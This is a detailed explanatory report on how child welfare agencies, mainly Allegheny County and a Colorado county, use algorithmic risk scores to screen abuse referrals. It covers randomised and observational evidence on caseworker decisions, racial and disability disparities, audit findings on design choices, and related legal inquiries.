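Workers partly compensated for wrong scores. Among referrals displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. When a referral should have had a mandatory flag, workers were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

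Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and did so noticeably only at the top of the scale. They screened in 66% of all referrals that showed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that showed one by mistake. Fogliato and colleagues, who reworked the analysis with regressions, describe this as a slight automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

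Later decisions suggest that the workers were right to investigate families whose scores were underestimated. Among screened-in referrals that showed a score from 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators make decisions about services without seeing the score, which makes those decisions a useful check.

Screeners may not have noticed the errors. They could still read the family's history in the data warehouse, and they had learned to screen before the tool existed. A screener who read those records and ignored a middling score would have made the same decisions. The study is good evidence that access to the original records protects families from a faulty tool, but weaker evidence that people can tell when a score is wrong.

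Workers were no more willing to go against the flag for one race than for the other. Among referrals that should have had a flag, screen-in rates rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. By contrast, research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that bail judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black, which widened the racial gap in detention.

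Both versions of the study report no significant change in racial disparity after the tool was introduced. This does not contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues, because a study of this size could easily miss a fall of 3.3 points. If the 11,802 referrals were divided evenly by race and period, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 3.6 points.

### What workers do with a score

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) describe the same fieldwork in more detail in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers relied on the score less when they knew something about the family that was missing from the model's data, or when they thought the model performed poorly on a particular kind of case. They also felt pressure from the organisation to take the score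 seriously.

In one observed case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and serious dental problems. In another case, a referral scored 20, but the screener wanted to screen it out because the child was already in custody.

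Nine of the thirteen workers said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary for general readers, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant. Black families tend to have more of these records, so discounting them would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. Five screeners did say they took account of racial bias in who gets reported, although workers generally denied basing decisions on a family's race.

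This is a plausible explanation for the smaller gap, but the interviews cannot establish it. They took place three years after the decisions in the simulation, when a later version of the tool was in use, and the researchers had shown workers the disparity figures before asking about fairness. If old records help to identify children in danger, discounting them also makes workers more likely to miss those children.

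Some of the workers' beliefs about the tool were wrong or out of date. One screener complained that it ignored the current allegation, although Version 2 had added the type of allegation in 2018. Another thought that any high-risk score required an investigation. Six workers either did not know what a medium score meant or did not find it helpful.

A more basic difference was that screeners mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the algorithm predicted whether the child would be removed within two years. Screeners asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was using drugs and whether the child was often alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that judging workers by how well they predict removal tests them on a task they were not trying to perform. That is a fair objection to the accuracy comparison, but it doesn't show that the workers' judgements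 about immediate safety were correct.

People may not remember accurately how they used a score, so recordings of their discussions are better evidence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, in a different trial from Grimon and Mills's. These teams looked at the score only after discussing the referral and reaching a view.

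When the score matched the caseworkers' view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen showed the predicted chance of removal for each score, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they didn't discuss it.

When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained the difference away. They said the model put too much weight on history or alcohol, or lacked some fact about the family. Several of these explanations were guesses, because the caseworkers had received little training in how the model worked. One team kept its decision to screen out a referral that scored 19, reasoning that the parents' substance use was in the past and the agency had already investigated it.

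Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals on which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the caseworkers moved from screening out to some form of investigation. A regression found no association between score and decision (p = 0.72). This is weak evidence that the scores had no influence, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out about 80% greater odds of being screened in for a referral scoring 10 points higher. Even if caseworkers had ignored the tool, some association would be expected, since their own assessments of risk should have matched its scores to some extent. The caseworkers may have based their decisions on different factors from those the model uses.

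The recordings come from a single county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. Douglas County's score also came with no default decision. In Allegheny, where the score had a default, screening of the highest-risk referrals changed markedly. The rules attached to a score may therefore matter more than the score itself, though the two counties differ in many other ways.

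*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had screened referrals before the tool was introduced. The senior workers were also much more likely to screen in a referral with a given score. As they leave, screening decisions could move closer to what the score alone would produce, including its wider racial gap. The study found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race, so there is no sign yet that staff turnover is widening the gap.

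## What did the randomised trial in Colorado find?

A trial in Colorado randomised whose risk scores the screening teams saw, so it could compare similar families screened with and without a score over the same months. None of the Allegheny studies could do this. Grimon and Mills found that children whose scores were available to the teams went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, although the teams investigated no more children overall. Racial gaps also appeared to narrow, but the trial included so few Black children that these estimates are very uncertain.

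### How the trial worked

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where 92% of residents are white and the median household income is about 15% above the national average. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about six social workers discuss the latest referrals and screen in about 30% of them.

The score closely resembles Allegheny's, with the same scale and prediction target. A score of 15 means a 14% predicted chance of removal, and a 20 means 48%. The model draws mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and doesn't use the current allegation. The team hears the allegation read aloud before anyone looks up the score. The score came with no default decision. State law would have made one awkward, because it requires teams to investigate some allegations and bars them from investigating reports that allege nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect,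 whatever the score.

From 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022, the software randomly assigned each household to an intervention or control group the first time it appeared. Teams used the same screen for both groups, but could see scores only for the intervention group. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills compare the two full groups, whether or not teams looked at the score, so they measure the effect of making a score available.

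A household was meant to keep its assignment if someone reported it again. Grimon and Mills contrast this with a 2022 trial of a similar tool by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman. This appears to be the Douglas County trial that produced the recordings of caseworkers' discussions. It randomised by team and day, so each new report gave a family another chance of being assigned to a team that could see its score. Over time the trial's two groups became more alike, which makes longer-term effects on children hard to detect.

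The tool's developers ran the randomisation in Grimon and Mills's trial, and a coding error they made overwrote some early assignments, so the researchers had to drop 238 children. The attempted fix introduced two more faults. About 80 children moved from the control group to the intervention group during the trial. Children with no mother on record were also assigned individually, and the whole sibling group then counted as treated if any one of them was, so three such siblings had only a one in eight chance of ending up in the control group. Grimon and Mills correct for this by adjusting for the number of siblings, and after that adjustment the two groups look much alike on the characteristics recorded before assignment.

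### Fewer hospital visits

The researchers obtained statewide records of hospital admissions and emergency visits. Unlike removals and repeat investigations, these outcomes are not the agency's own decisions.

The harm index combines six counts for each child: high-priority visits, injuries, emergency visits that better care might have prevented, substance exposure, deliberate injuries, and maltreatment diagnosed in hospital. Counting starts 30 days after assignment because an investigation can lead to medical care for a neglected condition.

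| Outcome | Change when the score was available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index, all children | −0.050 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Harm index, children referred in the trial's first year | −0.062 standard deviations | 0.032 |
| Injury admissions | −21% | 0.068 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index | about −60% | 0.004 |

The fall of 0.05 standard deviations looks small partly because most children in the trial never had a serious hospital visit. Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not, a difference about nine times the reduction. Earlier drafts reported a 29% fall in injuries, based on 3,431 of the children. The 21% figure covers the full sample and narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

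The main result only just passes that threshold, and it depends somewhat on how the researchers define harm. Their registered plan listed hospital outcomes but did not specify how to combine them. Four other ways of combining them also show less harm, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. Under the extreme assumption that none of the roughly 80 children who switched groups had harmful visits, the fall shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations and the p-value rises to 0.101. The evidence favours a real benefit, but a small change could make it inconclusive.

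The drop in the worst 1% is statistically stronger, although the researchers had not planned that test. The drop represents about 20 fewer children with extreme levels of harm. Grimon and Mills use that number to estimate that the tool saved the public $1.25 million, while it cost about $280,000 to build and run over two years. They assume that each of the 20 children would otherwise have become a victim of maltreatment, but many may already have been victims.

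Fewer hospital visits could also mean that frightened parents were avoiding hospitals. The other records give little sign of this. The total number of visits fell by only about 1%, and lower-priority visits rose slightly, with neither change distinguishable from zero. (The researchers also checked cancer-related visits, which maltreatment should not affect, but these were too rare to be informative.)

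Unlike the hospital records, the agency's own files showed no clear benefit to children. The share of children reported again fell by 1.8 percentage points from 61%, and the share removed from home rose by 0.3 points from 3.5%, both well within the range of chance. These figures could cast doubt on the hospital result, since less maltreatment should lead to fewer reports. But the estimate is also consistent with a fall of nearly 6 points in repeat referrals, and reports depend on callers as well as on what happens to the child.

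### Better choices without following the score

Without the score, teams were roughly as likely to investigate high-scoring children as low-scoring ones, and seeing the score changed this very little. More investigations of high-scoring children therefore do not explain the result. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, and teams often decided whether to investigate based on the current allegation, whatever the family's history.

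Grimon and Mills argue that teams instead chose better among children with similar scores. Among screened-out children, those whose scores had been available later suffered less harm. Random assignment should have given both groups the same risk at the start, and nobody investigated these children on their first referral, so the difference suggests that teams got better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Investigators also found more injuries among the children whom teams screened in with the score.

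There is a possible reason in the teams' notes. With the score available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Workers who no longer have to piece together years of records may have more attention left for what the caller has just reported. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult referrals, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty, and the score made no measurable difference to later harm where the notes recorded none.

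This account fits the results, but it came partly from searching the data for explanations, and the changes in vocabulary are small. The researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted teams to think harder about the family's history. The pattern of investigations also depends on the choice of sample. An early draft reported that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-risk children, but this odd result disappeared once the researchers excluded 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

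### Gaps in harm, and a corrected test

Without the score, Black children, Hispanic children, low-income children and girls had higher average harm than other children, though the estimated difference for Black children was very imprecise. Making the score available appeared to cut each gap by more than half.

| Group, compared with all other children | Gap in the harm index without the score | Estimated reduction in the gap | p-value for the change |
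|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | 62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | 82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 0.09 | 80% | 0.101 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 0.11 | 55% | 0.172 |

None of these reductions is statistically significant. For Black children, the 95% confidence interval is so wide that the gap could have vanished or more than doubled.

Earlier versions of the paper addressed this with a joint test of whether all four reductions could be due to chance. The test rejected that possibility, with a p-value below 0.01 and in one draft below 0.001. Grimon and Mills have since found that this result came from a software error. They had run the same regression four times, once for each group, and had given the variable for group membership the same name each time. The command they used to combine the regressions in Stata, a statistics program, cannot handle variables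 that share a name in this way. They calculated the test by hand and found that the command's result was wrong.

Without that result, the evidence for narrower gaps in harm consists of four estimates that point the same way, each of which could easily be due to chance. The estimates also cover overlapping groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A Hispanic girl whose family receives food stamps, for example, counts towards three of them.

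Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a summary from September 2023, had already repeated the stronger claim. Citing a 2023 version of the Colorado study, it reported reductions of 56% in the gap in hospitalisations and 50% in the gap in investigations. It marked both as statistically significant but did not say which test it was relying on, so the Stata error may or may not explain the hospitalisation result. The corrected paper reports no significant reduction in the hospital gap for any group or in the overall racial gap in investigations.

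### Investigations of low-scoring Black children

In the control group, teams screened in Black children far more often than others, and the gap was still 19 percentage points after adjusting for the risk score. Making the score available narrowed the gap most clearly among children who scored below the median. Black children in this group were 43 points more likely than others to be investigated when teams did not have the score, and making it available removed nearly all of this difference. Among children above the median, the gap stayed at about 11 points.

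In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed most among the highest-scoring referrals, which were sent for investigation by default. Colorado had no such default, and the gap narrowed there because teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. The trial found no detectable rise in harm recorded by hospitals among those children, although the sample is too small to exclude one.

Grimon and Mills explain the change with a simple model. A worker sees a noisy signal m of a child's risk and estimates the true risk r as:

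E[r | m] = (1 − γ)α + γm

Here α is the average risk the worker expects, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the signal. Suppose a worker believes that average risk, on some scale, is 40 for Black children and 20 for white children, and sees a signal of 10 for one child of each race. If γ is 0.5, the worker estimates their risks as 25 and 15. If better information raises γ to 0.8, the estimates become 16 and 12. The gap shrinks from 10 to 4 because the worker relies less on beliefs about each group.

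The model can explain why the gap narrowed, but not quite why it narrowed only at low scores. In the model, the difference between the two estimates shrinks by the same amount whatever the signal, so it should shrink for high-scoring children too. That would change decisions only for children near the point where a team chooses to investigate, which might explain the trial's result. Grimon and Mills also suggest that a low score may have replaced a stereotype or given workers the confidence to screen a child out.

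These findings depend on data from about 170 Black children. When the researchers divide them by group and score, the smallest cell may hold as few as 23 children. Because a team makes one decision for the whole family, a single decision about three siblings can change the investigation rate in a cell of that size by 13 percentage points.

| Children compared | Racial gap in investigations without the score | Change with the score | 95% margin of error on the change |
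|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 20 points | −13 | ±21 |
| Below-median scores | 43 points | −40 | ±35 |
| Below-median scores, leaving out children of unknown race | 24 points | −42 | ±35 |
| Below-median scores, adding race from hospital records | 26 points | −22 | ±32 |

Missing data on race matter almost as much as the sample size. The agency had no recorded race for 29% of the children, and the main analysis counts them as white. Including them lowers the comparison group's investigation rate from 42% to 27%, which makes the original racial gap look much larger. Leaving them out cuts that gap from 43 points to 24. The estimated change is then larger than the gap, so low-scoring Black children would be less likely than others to be investigated.

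The researchers' registered plan was to test the full scale from 1 to 20 instead of splitting children at the median. The estimate from that test also suggests a narrower gap but is not statistically significant. Every specification in the table suggests that the score reduced the disparity in investigations, so a reduction is more likely than not, though its size is almost unknown.

### Simulating decisions by the algorithm alone

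The law would not have allowed a trial group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills simulated one using the control group. Their hypothetical rule selects the highest-scoring 30% of children for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated.

For children about whom the rule and the team agreed, the hospital records already show the outcome. The other cases need assumptions. Where a team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. Where the rule would have investigated a child whom the team screened out, they calculated:

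simulated harm = max(y − R, H)

In this formula, y is the child's recorded harm, R is an assumed benefit of investigation, and H is the lowest possible value of the index, which applies to a child with no relevant visits. They then repeated this for a range of values of R.

In this simulation, workers who could see the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, unless an investigation reduces harm by more than one standard deviation. That would be a huge effect, about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The gap between the two policies is not statistically significant, so the simulation can't show that workers beat the algorithm. But given how generous its assumptions were, it is hard to argue that letting the algorithm decide would have brought a large improvement. A better predictor might do more, since a hypothetical rule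 that knew which children would later suffer the most harm could outperform the workers if investigations prevent enough of that harm.

If the algorithm had decided alone, it would also have screened in significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own, whereas the workers showed no clear disparity against either group. Grimon and Mills suspect that the extra investigations would not have been justified, because even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, they would not have reduced harm more than workers did with the score. For each group they examined, the estimated gap in investigations was smaller when workers used the score than when the algorithm decided alone, though some of the differences are imprecisely estimated. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern for Black and white children in Allegheny.

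### Would a mandatory threshold have helped?

A county could also leave most decisions to workers but require an investigation above a certain score. To see what such a rule might add, the researchers looked at children whom teams had screened out despite a score of 20. In the control group, these children later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so requiring investigations might have caught some serious cases. When teams could see the score, later harm among the children they screened out at 20 was only 0.1 standard deviations above the control group's average. Teams still declined to investigate many high-scoring children, but they seemed to be choosing safer ones.

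On this evidence, letting workers see the score would achieve most of the gain from a mandatory threshold. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference among children who scored 20 has a p-value of 0.07. The comparison also covers only harm. It does not test whether a threshold would make decisions more equal across races, which is the main benefit Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute to Allegheny's default.

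### A county with few Black families

The small number of Black children in the trial is partly a problem of precision, which a larger trial could solve. If the score truly narrows the overall racial gap in investigations by 13 points, as the trial estimated, a similar trial would need between 900 and 1,000 Black children to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Colorado trial had fewer than a fifth of that number. This calculation uses the usual rule that quadrupling a sample halves the margin of error. The trial's main finding on hospital harm does not have this weakness, because it draws on the whole sample.

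More data from the Colorado county would not show whether its workers and families resemble those elsewhere. Among children with the same score, the county's racial gap was about three times Allegheny's, which left more room for improvement. Its workers decide in teams, and they had received training in treating families of different cultures fairly and had helped to design the tool. Larger teams showed larger equity gains on some measures, though the county did not assign team sizes at random. In Allegheny, where about half of referrals involve a Black child, screeners make recommendations individually and have much more experience with Black families. It is unclear whether a score would change their assumptions in the same way.

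Evidence from a more diverse county gives limited support to the trial's findings. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large western county where the records listed 17% of children as Black. Its teams used a very similar score but, for technical reasons, could see it only in morning meetings. Access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, much as it did for low-scoring Black children in the trial. The effect faded with time, so a 17-month trial may overstate what a permanent tool would achieve. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one, though, because morning and afternoon meetings handled somewhat different referrals.

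## How did design choices change which families were flagged?

In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyses data for human rights investigations, examined how the AFST would have scored the same families if its developers had built it differently. Their audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, found that the choice of records and the way the tool combined children's scores changed which families it labelled high-risk. It also found that some of the records added almost nothing to the tool's measured accuracy.

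### The data and the version

Allegheny County gave the auditors about 82,000 de-identified records of children referred between 2010 and 2014. The records contained about 800 variables and were very similar to those that Vaithianathan and colleagues had extracted to develop Version 2 of the tool. The county also supplied the weights for several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021.

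The auditors did most of their analysis on the model in use in July 2021. They call it V2.1 because it differed slightly from the published Version 2, and they call its successor V3. But according to the dates given earlier, the county had been using Version 3 since July 2019, so the auditors' V2.1 may be the model that other researchers call Version 3.

The ACLU team declined to say whether the tool is fair. They report error rates and accuracy by race only to show how much these figures depend on design choices. They argue that nobody can say what counts as an error when the model predicts the agency's own future actions and its scores help shape those actions. HRDAG later titled its summary of the work *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, but wrote in the text only that the tool could be discriminating against parents with disabilities.

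### One label for the whole household

The auditors describe a hypothetical referral that names three children. The alleged victim is aged 5 and scores 5, while the other two, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The county could show screeners all three scores, only the alleged victim's, or only the highest. Under its actual rules, the score of 18 puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol, so the default is to investigate, even though the alleged victim's own score is low.

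One reason to use the highest score is that the county required staff to assess every child on a referral long before it had the AFST. Its documentation for Version 1 also describes the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary", and an investigator who visits the home will see all three children anyway. But a tool can use the highest score without hiding the others. Grimon and Mills show that the tool in the Colorado trial emphasises the highest score and lists each child's score beside it.

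Using the highest score also changes what a high score means. About 15% of children score 18 or above. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of n children in a household did so would be:

1 − (1 − 0.15)ⁿ

If each child had an independent 15% chance of being scored high-risk, the chance that at least one child in a household would be was 15% with one child, 39% with three and 56% with five. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real increase is smaller, but larger households are still more likely to be labelled high-risk.

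Scoring a household by its highest-scoring child can also widen a racial gap. Suppose 20% of Black children and 12% of white children score 18 or above, a gap of 8 percentage points. If each household has three children whose scores are independent, 49% of Black households and 32% of white households have at least one child scoring 18 or above, a gap of 17 points.

The auditors found a similar pattern in the 2010–2014 test data. When they scored children individually, the shares of Black and non-Black families receiving each score were similar, with differences mainly at 1 and 20. The household protocol labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. (The auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the referral as Black.) Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so household size does not explain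 the difference. These figures show how the protocol would have labelled past referrals before anyone overrode it.

### Measuring children but labelling households

The developers mostly tested the AFST by comparing each child's own score with what happened to that child. Screeners never see most of those scores, so this test can overstate how well the label they do see performs.

Suppose a county receives referrals for 20 households with three children each. Ten are like the family above, with one child scoring 18, and the other ten have no high scores. In four of the first ten, the child who scored 18 later enters foster care, and no other child in any household does. An evaluator could calculate the false positive rate in three ways.

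| What the evaluator compares | Flagged without a removal | All without a removal | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's own score with that child's outcome | 6 children | 56 children | 11% |
| The household's label with each child's outcome | 26 children | 56 children | 46% |
| The household's label with whether any child was removed | 6 households | 16 households | 38% |

Every row uses the same model and outcomes. The last row is closest to the decision staff make, since they screen the whole referral in or out. The example exaggerates the difference because siblings often enter foster care together.

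The auditors tested six combinations of scores and outcomes on the Allegheny data. The tool often performed best when they used the developers' method of measuring it. When they used the highest score or the household label instead, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false positives and larger racial differences.

The auditors also objected to how the developers compared accuracy by race. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported an AUC of about 74% for Black children and 77% for others. Each figure measures how well the tool ranks children within one group, but the county uses one scale for everyone. The auditors therefore added cross-AUC, which compares children across groups, for example by calculating how often a non-Black child who later entered foster care outranks a Black child who did not. By this measure, the tool performed significantly worse for Black people under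 every way of grouping the scores.

### Taking records out of the model

To find out how much particular records mattered, the auditors removed them from the training data and rebuilt the model by the same procedure. Juvenile probation records were an obvious candidate for removal because they showed some of the largest racial differences. In the 2010–2014 data, 27% of Black households had a member with such a record, compared with 9% of other households. The model counts these records regardless of how old they are or what the offence was.

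Without the juvenile probation data, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, or about two more wrongly ranked pairs of children in every 1,000. But among families with a juvenile probation record, the share labelled high-risk fell by over 10%.

Both results are possible because AUC averages over every pair of children, while the label depends on which side of a cutoff a family's score falls on. Other information in the model about the same families, such as earlier referrals, can also partly replace what the auditors removed. The baseline of 0.739 was lower than the 0.760 the developers reported for Version 2, and that difference is about ten times the effect of removing the probation records.

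But the AUC can't show how many of the families who lost the label had children who later entered foster care, which a county would want to know before it dropped the data. Vaithianathan and colleagues say they considered accuracy in the high-risk group and for each race, as well as overall performance, when they chose among types of model. Removing records also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of children flagged. Scores are ranks, so if the developers rescaled the new model, about 15% of children would still score 18 or above, and other children would replace those whose scores fell below 18.

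### Records that never expire

Juvenile probation is one of several inputs that the developers call "ever in" variables. Each records whether a person has ever appeared in a government database. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail is permanently marked as having been there, even if they were never convicted.

| Marker in the 2010–2014 data | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
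| Anyone ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Anyone ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Anyone ever eligible for at least one of several public benefits | 97% | 80% |

A marker that 97% of Black households have does little to distinguish one Black family from another. If the model treats it as a sign of risk, the marker mainly separates nearly all Black families from the fifth of other families who don't have it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly warns that appearing in benefit records may indicate poverty more than danger to a child. However, the benefit figures describe the data the county holds, and Version 2 had dropped the public benefit records that Version 1 used.

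Removing all the "ever in" variables also lowered the AUC to 0.737 and reduced racial disparity less than the table might suggest. Among referrals that named five or more people, the high-risk protocol would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the variables narrowed that gap from 17.4 points to 15.6.

The auditors also object that families can't change these markers, even if parents attend treatment or stay out of trouble for twenty years. Parents can't challenge a score they never see, either. In *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, an ACLU lawyer told the ABA Journal that the ACLU knew of no agency that disclosed scores to parents. Screeners can discount an old record, as Colorado caseworkers sometimes did when Eiermann and colleagues recorded them. But Allegheny's screeners don't see the exact values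 behind a score, so they have to guess which records raised it.

Old records may still help predict risk, but a permanent marker is only one way to use them. Version 2 included the number of days since a person last used behavioural health services, so the effect of a record could change over time. The developers could have tested similar measures for jail and probation.

### Behavioural health and disability

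Behavioural health records cover mental health and substance use services. Some of the conditions they record count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). V2.1 gave weight to three variables from these records: whether the alleged victim had ever used these services, whether the alleged perpetrator had, and how recently a parent had.

The auditors compared people whose data were identical except for the marker on the alleged perpetrator. Those with the marker scored between 0 and 3 points higher. For a child who would otherwise score 15, three more points could trigger the high-risk protocol. Yet when the auditors rebuilt the model without any behavioural health data, its AUC was again very similar.

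Only people who use public services appear in these records. A parent who sees a private therapist has no marker, while a parent with the same condition who relies on a county clinic does. The variable therefore partly measures how a family gets its care.

The county and the developers defend using this information. In Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, a March 2023 Associated Press (AP) article, the county says that disability data can predict the outcomes and that parents with disabilities may need more support. It says it considered Supplemental Security Income, a federal disability benefit, partly because children with disabilities are more likely to be abused or neglected. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, paper or computerized, that ignored parents' mental health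 and substance use.

These replies give reasons why a caseworker might want to know about a parent's health, but not why the model needs the records if it is about as accurate without them. The county's point about disabled children also doesn't justify raising a score because of a parent's disability. Traci LaLiberte, a child welfare researcher at the University of Minnesota, told the AP that there is no evidence that people with disabilities harm their children at higher rates, although they are over-represented in the system. If officials remove disabled parents' children too readily, a model trained on removals will learn to treat disability as a risk.

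### Who makes these decisions?

The auditors argue that choices like these are policy decisions, even when developers present them as technical ones. Equally accurate models can flag different families, so accuracy alone can't determine which to use. The ACLU of Florida writes that choosing one model over another decides whom the agency will regard as needing investigation.

Their best-known example is the cutoff for selecting variables in Version 1. The developers called it "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their 2017 report and said it came from trial and error. The cutoff could have determined whether a family's diagnoses or history of benefits affected its score. The developers told the AP that the footnote referred to work done more than five years earlier, when they explored over 800 variables.

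Version 2 selected variables with LASSO regression, which removed that cutoff but still required the developers to choose among models. The auditors report that the developers chose the simplest model whose AUC was within one standard error of the best. By following this common and sensible rule, the developers accepted slightly lower measured accuracy for simplicity, so they could have accepted a similar loss to leave out juvenile probation records.

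According to the AP, the Allegheny tool's developers left criminal history and ZIP codes out of a tool for Los Angeles County because residents feared that including them would reinforce racial bias, but kept using such data in Allegheny. When the AP asked about the inconsistency, they pointed to their published methods.

The developers do not appear to have made all these decisions on their own. The auditors themselves say that the county helped write the protocols, which determine the effect of a high score. According to its current web page, the county also engaged with the community and commissioned an ethical review while developing the tool. Before 2016, each screener decided how much a jail record should count. The model made those judgements consistent and open to audit, but the auditors object that they then applied to every family without political debate.

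The county's main answer to critics who want to restrict the data comes from the ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. In its response to the review, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) agreed that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". This is a good argument against returning to much less accurate decisions, but a poor reason to keep a set of records that improves the AUC by 0.002, especially when Black households are three times as likely as others to have such a record.

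The county has not publicly responded to the audit in detail. The auditors asked it for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. A county spokesman also declined to answer the AP's detailed questions about the criticisms.

### What may have changed since V2.1

As far as the auditors knew, the rule that labels a household by its highest-scoring child was still in use when the audit was published. Any model used with that rule will tend to flag larger households more often. The figures of 33% and 20% are less reliable because they depend on V2.1 and on families referred more than a decade ago.

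The tests that removed records apply only to V2.1. A newer model might depend more or less on juvenile probation records, and the county told the AP that it had since removed some variables, including welfare benefits and birth records.

The later model may raise greater concerns about disability. Version 2 left out most behavioural health variables because the county's system for classifying diagnoses had changed, and Vaithianathan and colleagues said at the time that they were working to restore them. The auditors report that the model they call V3 again used diagnoses of specific mental and behavioural disorders. They could not test how much these diagnoses affected scores, so the three-point figure may be too high or too low for that version. The county's current web page describes the AFST as in use but doesn't name the version.

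### The federal inquiry and the Hackney case

The AP first reported on the US Justice Department's interest in January 2023. According to that report, carried by the radio station WESA (2023), several people had filed civil rights complaints about the AFST the previous autumn. Two sources said that lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file. In March, the AP reported that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups.

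The department has not publicly confirmed the investigation. Robin Frank, a lawyer for one of the families, told the ABA Journal that the department formally opened it in February 2023, but the department declined to comment. The AP also says its reporting launched a civil rights investigation. As of December 2026, no major news outlet appears to have reported a finding, a settlement or a closure, so it is unclear whether the investigation is still active.

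Frank's clients were Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose baby daughter entered foster care in November 2021 after a hospital treated her for dehydration. Frank says a caseworker told the couple "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. The county says it does not share the score beyond call screening, which is hard to reconcile with Frank's account. It has refused to tell the family whether the tool scored them or what the score was.

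The Hackneys also filed a separate lawsuit on 29 February 2024, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. It accuses the county and several employees of disability discrimination. NCCPR (2026), citing WPXI, reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss the case. NCCPR expects the AFST to come under scrutiny if there is a trial, although the defendants are the county and its staff.

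The parents could win their suit without showing anything about the algorithm. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) quotes the complaint's account of the original referral, which said that both parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. A supervisor then cited the parents' apparent disabilities when asking for emergency custody. Staff therefore knew about the disabilities from the referral, whatever score the tool may have given.

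## What happened in other agencies?

Unlike Allegheny County, the Oregon Department of Human Services (DHS) built a fairness criterion into its screening model. Hotline staff used the model, called the Safety at Screening Tool, from December 2018 until mid-2022. The state published error rates by race calculated from old records, but it does not appear to have published any results from the years when staff used the tool. Even less is public about most other agencies.

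### How Oregon's tool worked

In 2018, Oregon's staff screened in 51% of 85,974 reports, up from 43% of a smaller number in 2012. In a November 2019 technical report, Oregon DHS argued that staff could better choose which reports to investigate. Within two years, 13% of investigated reports had led to a child's removal, as had 8% of the reports staff screened out.

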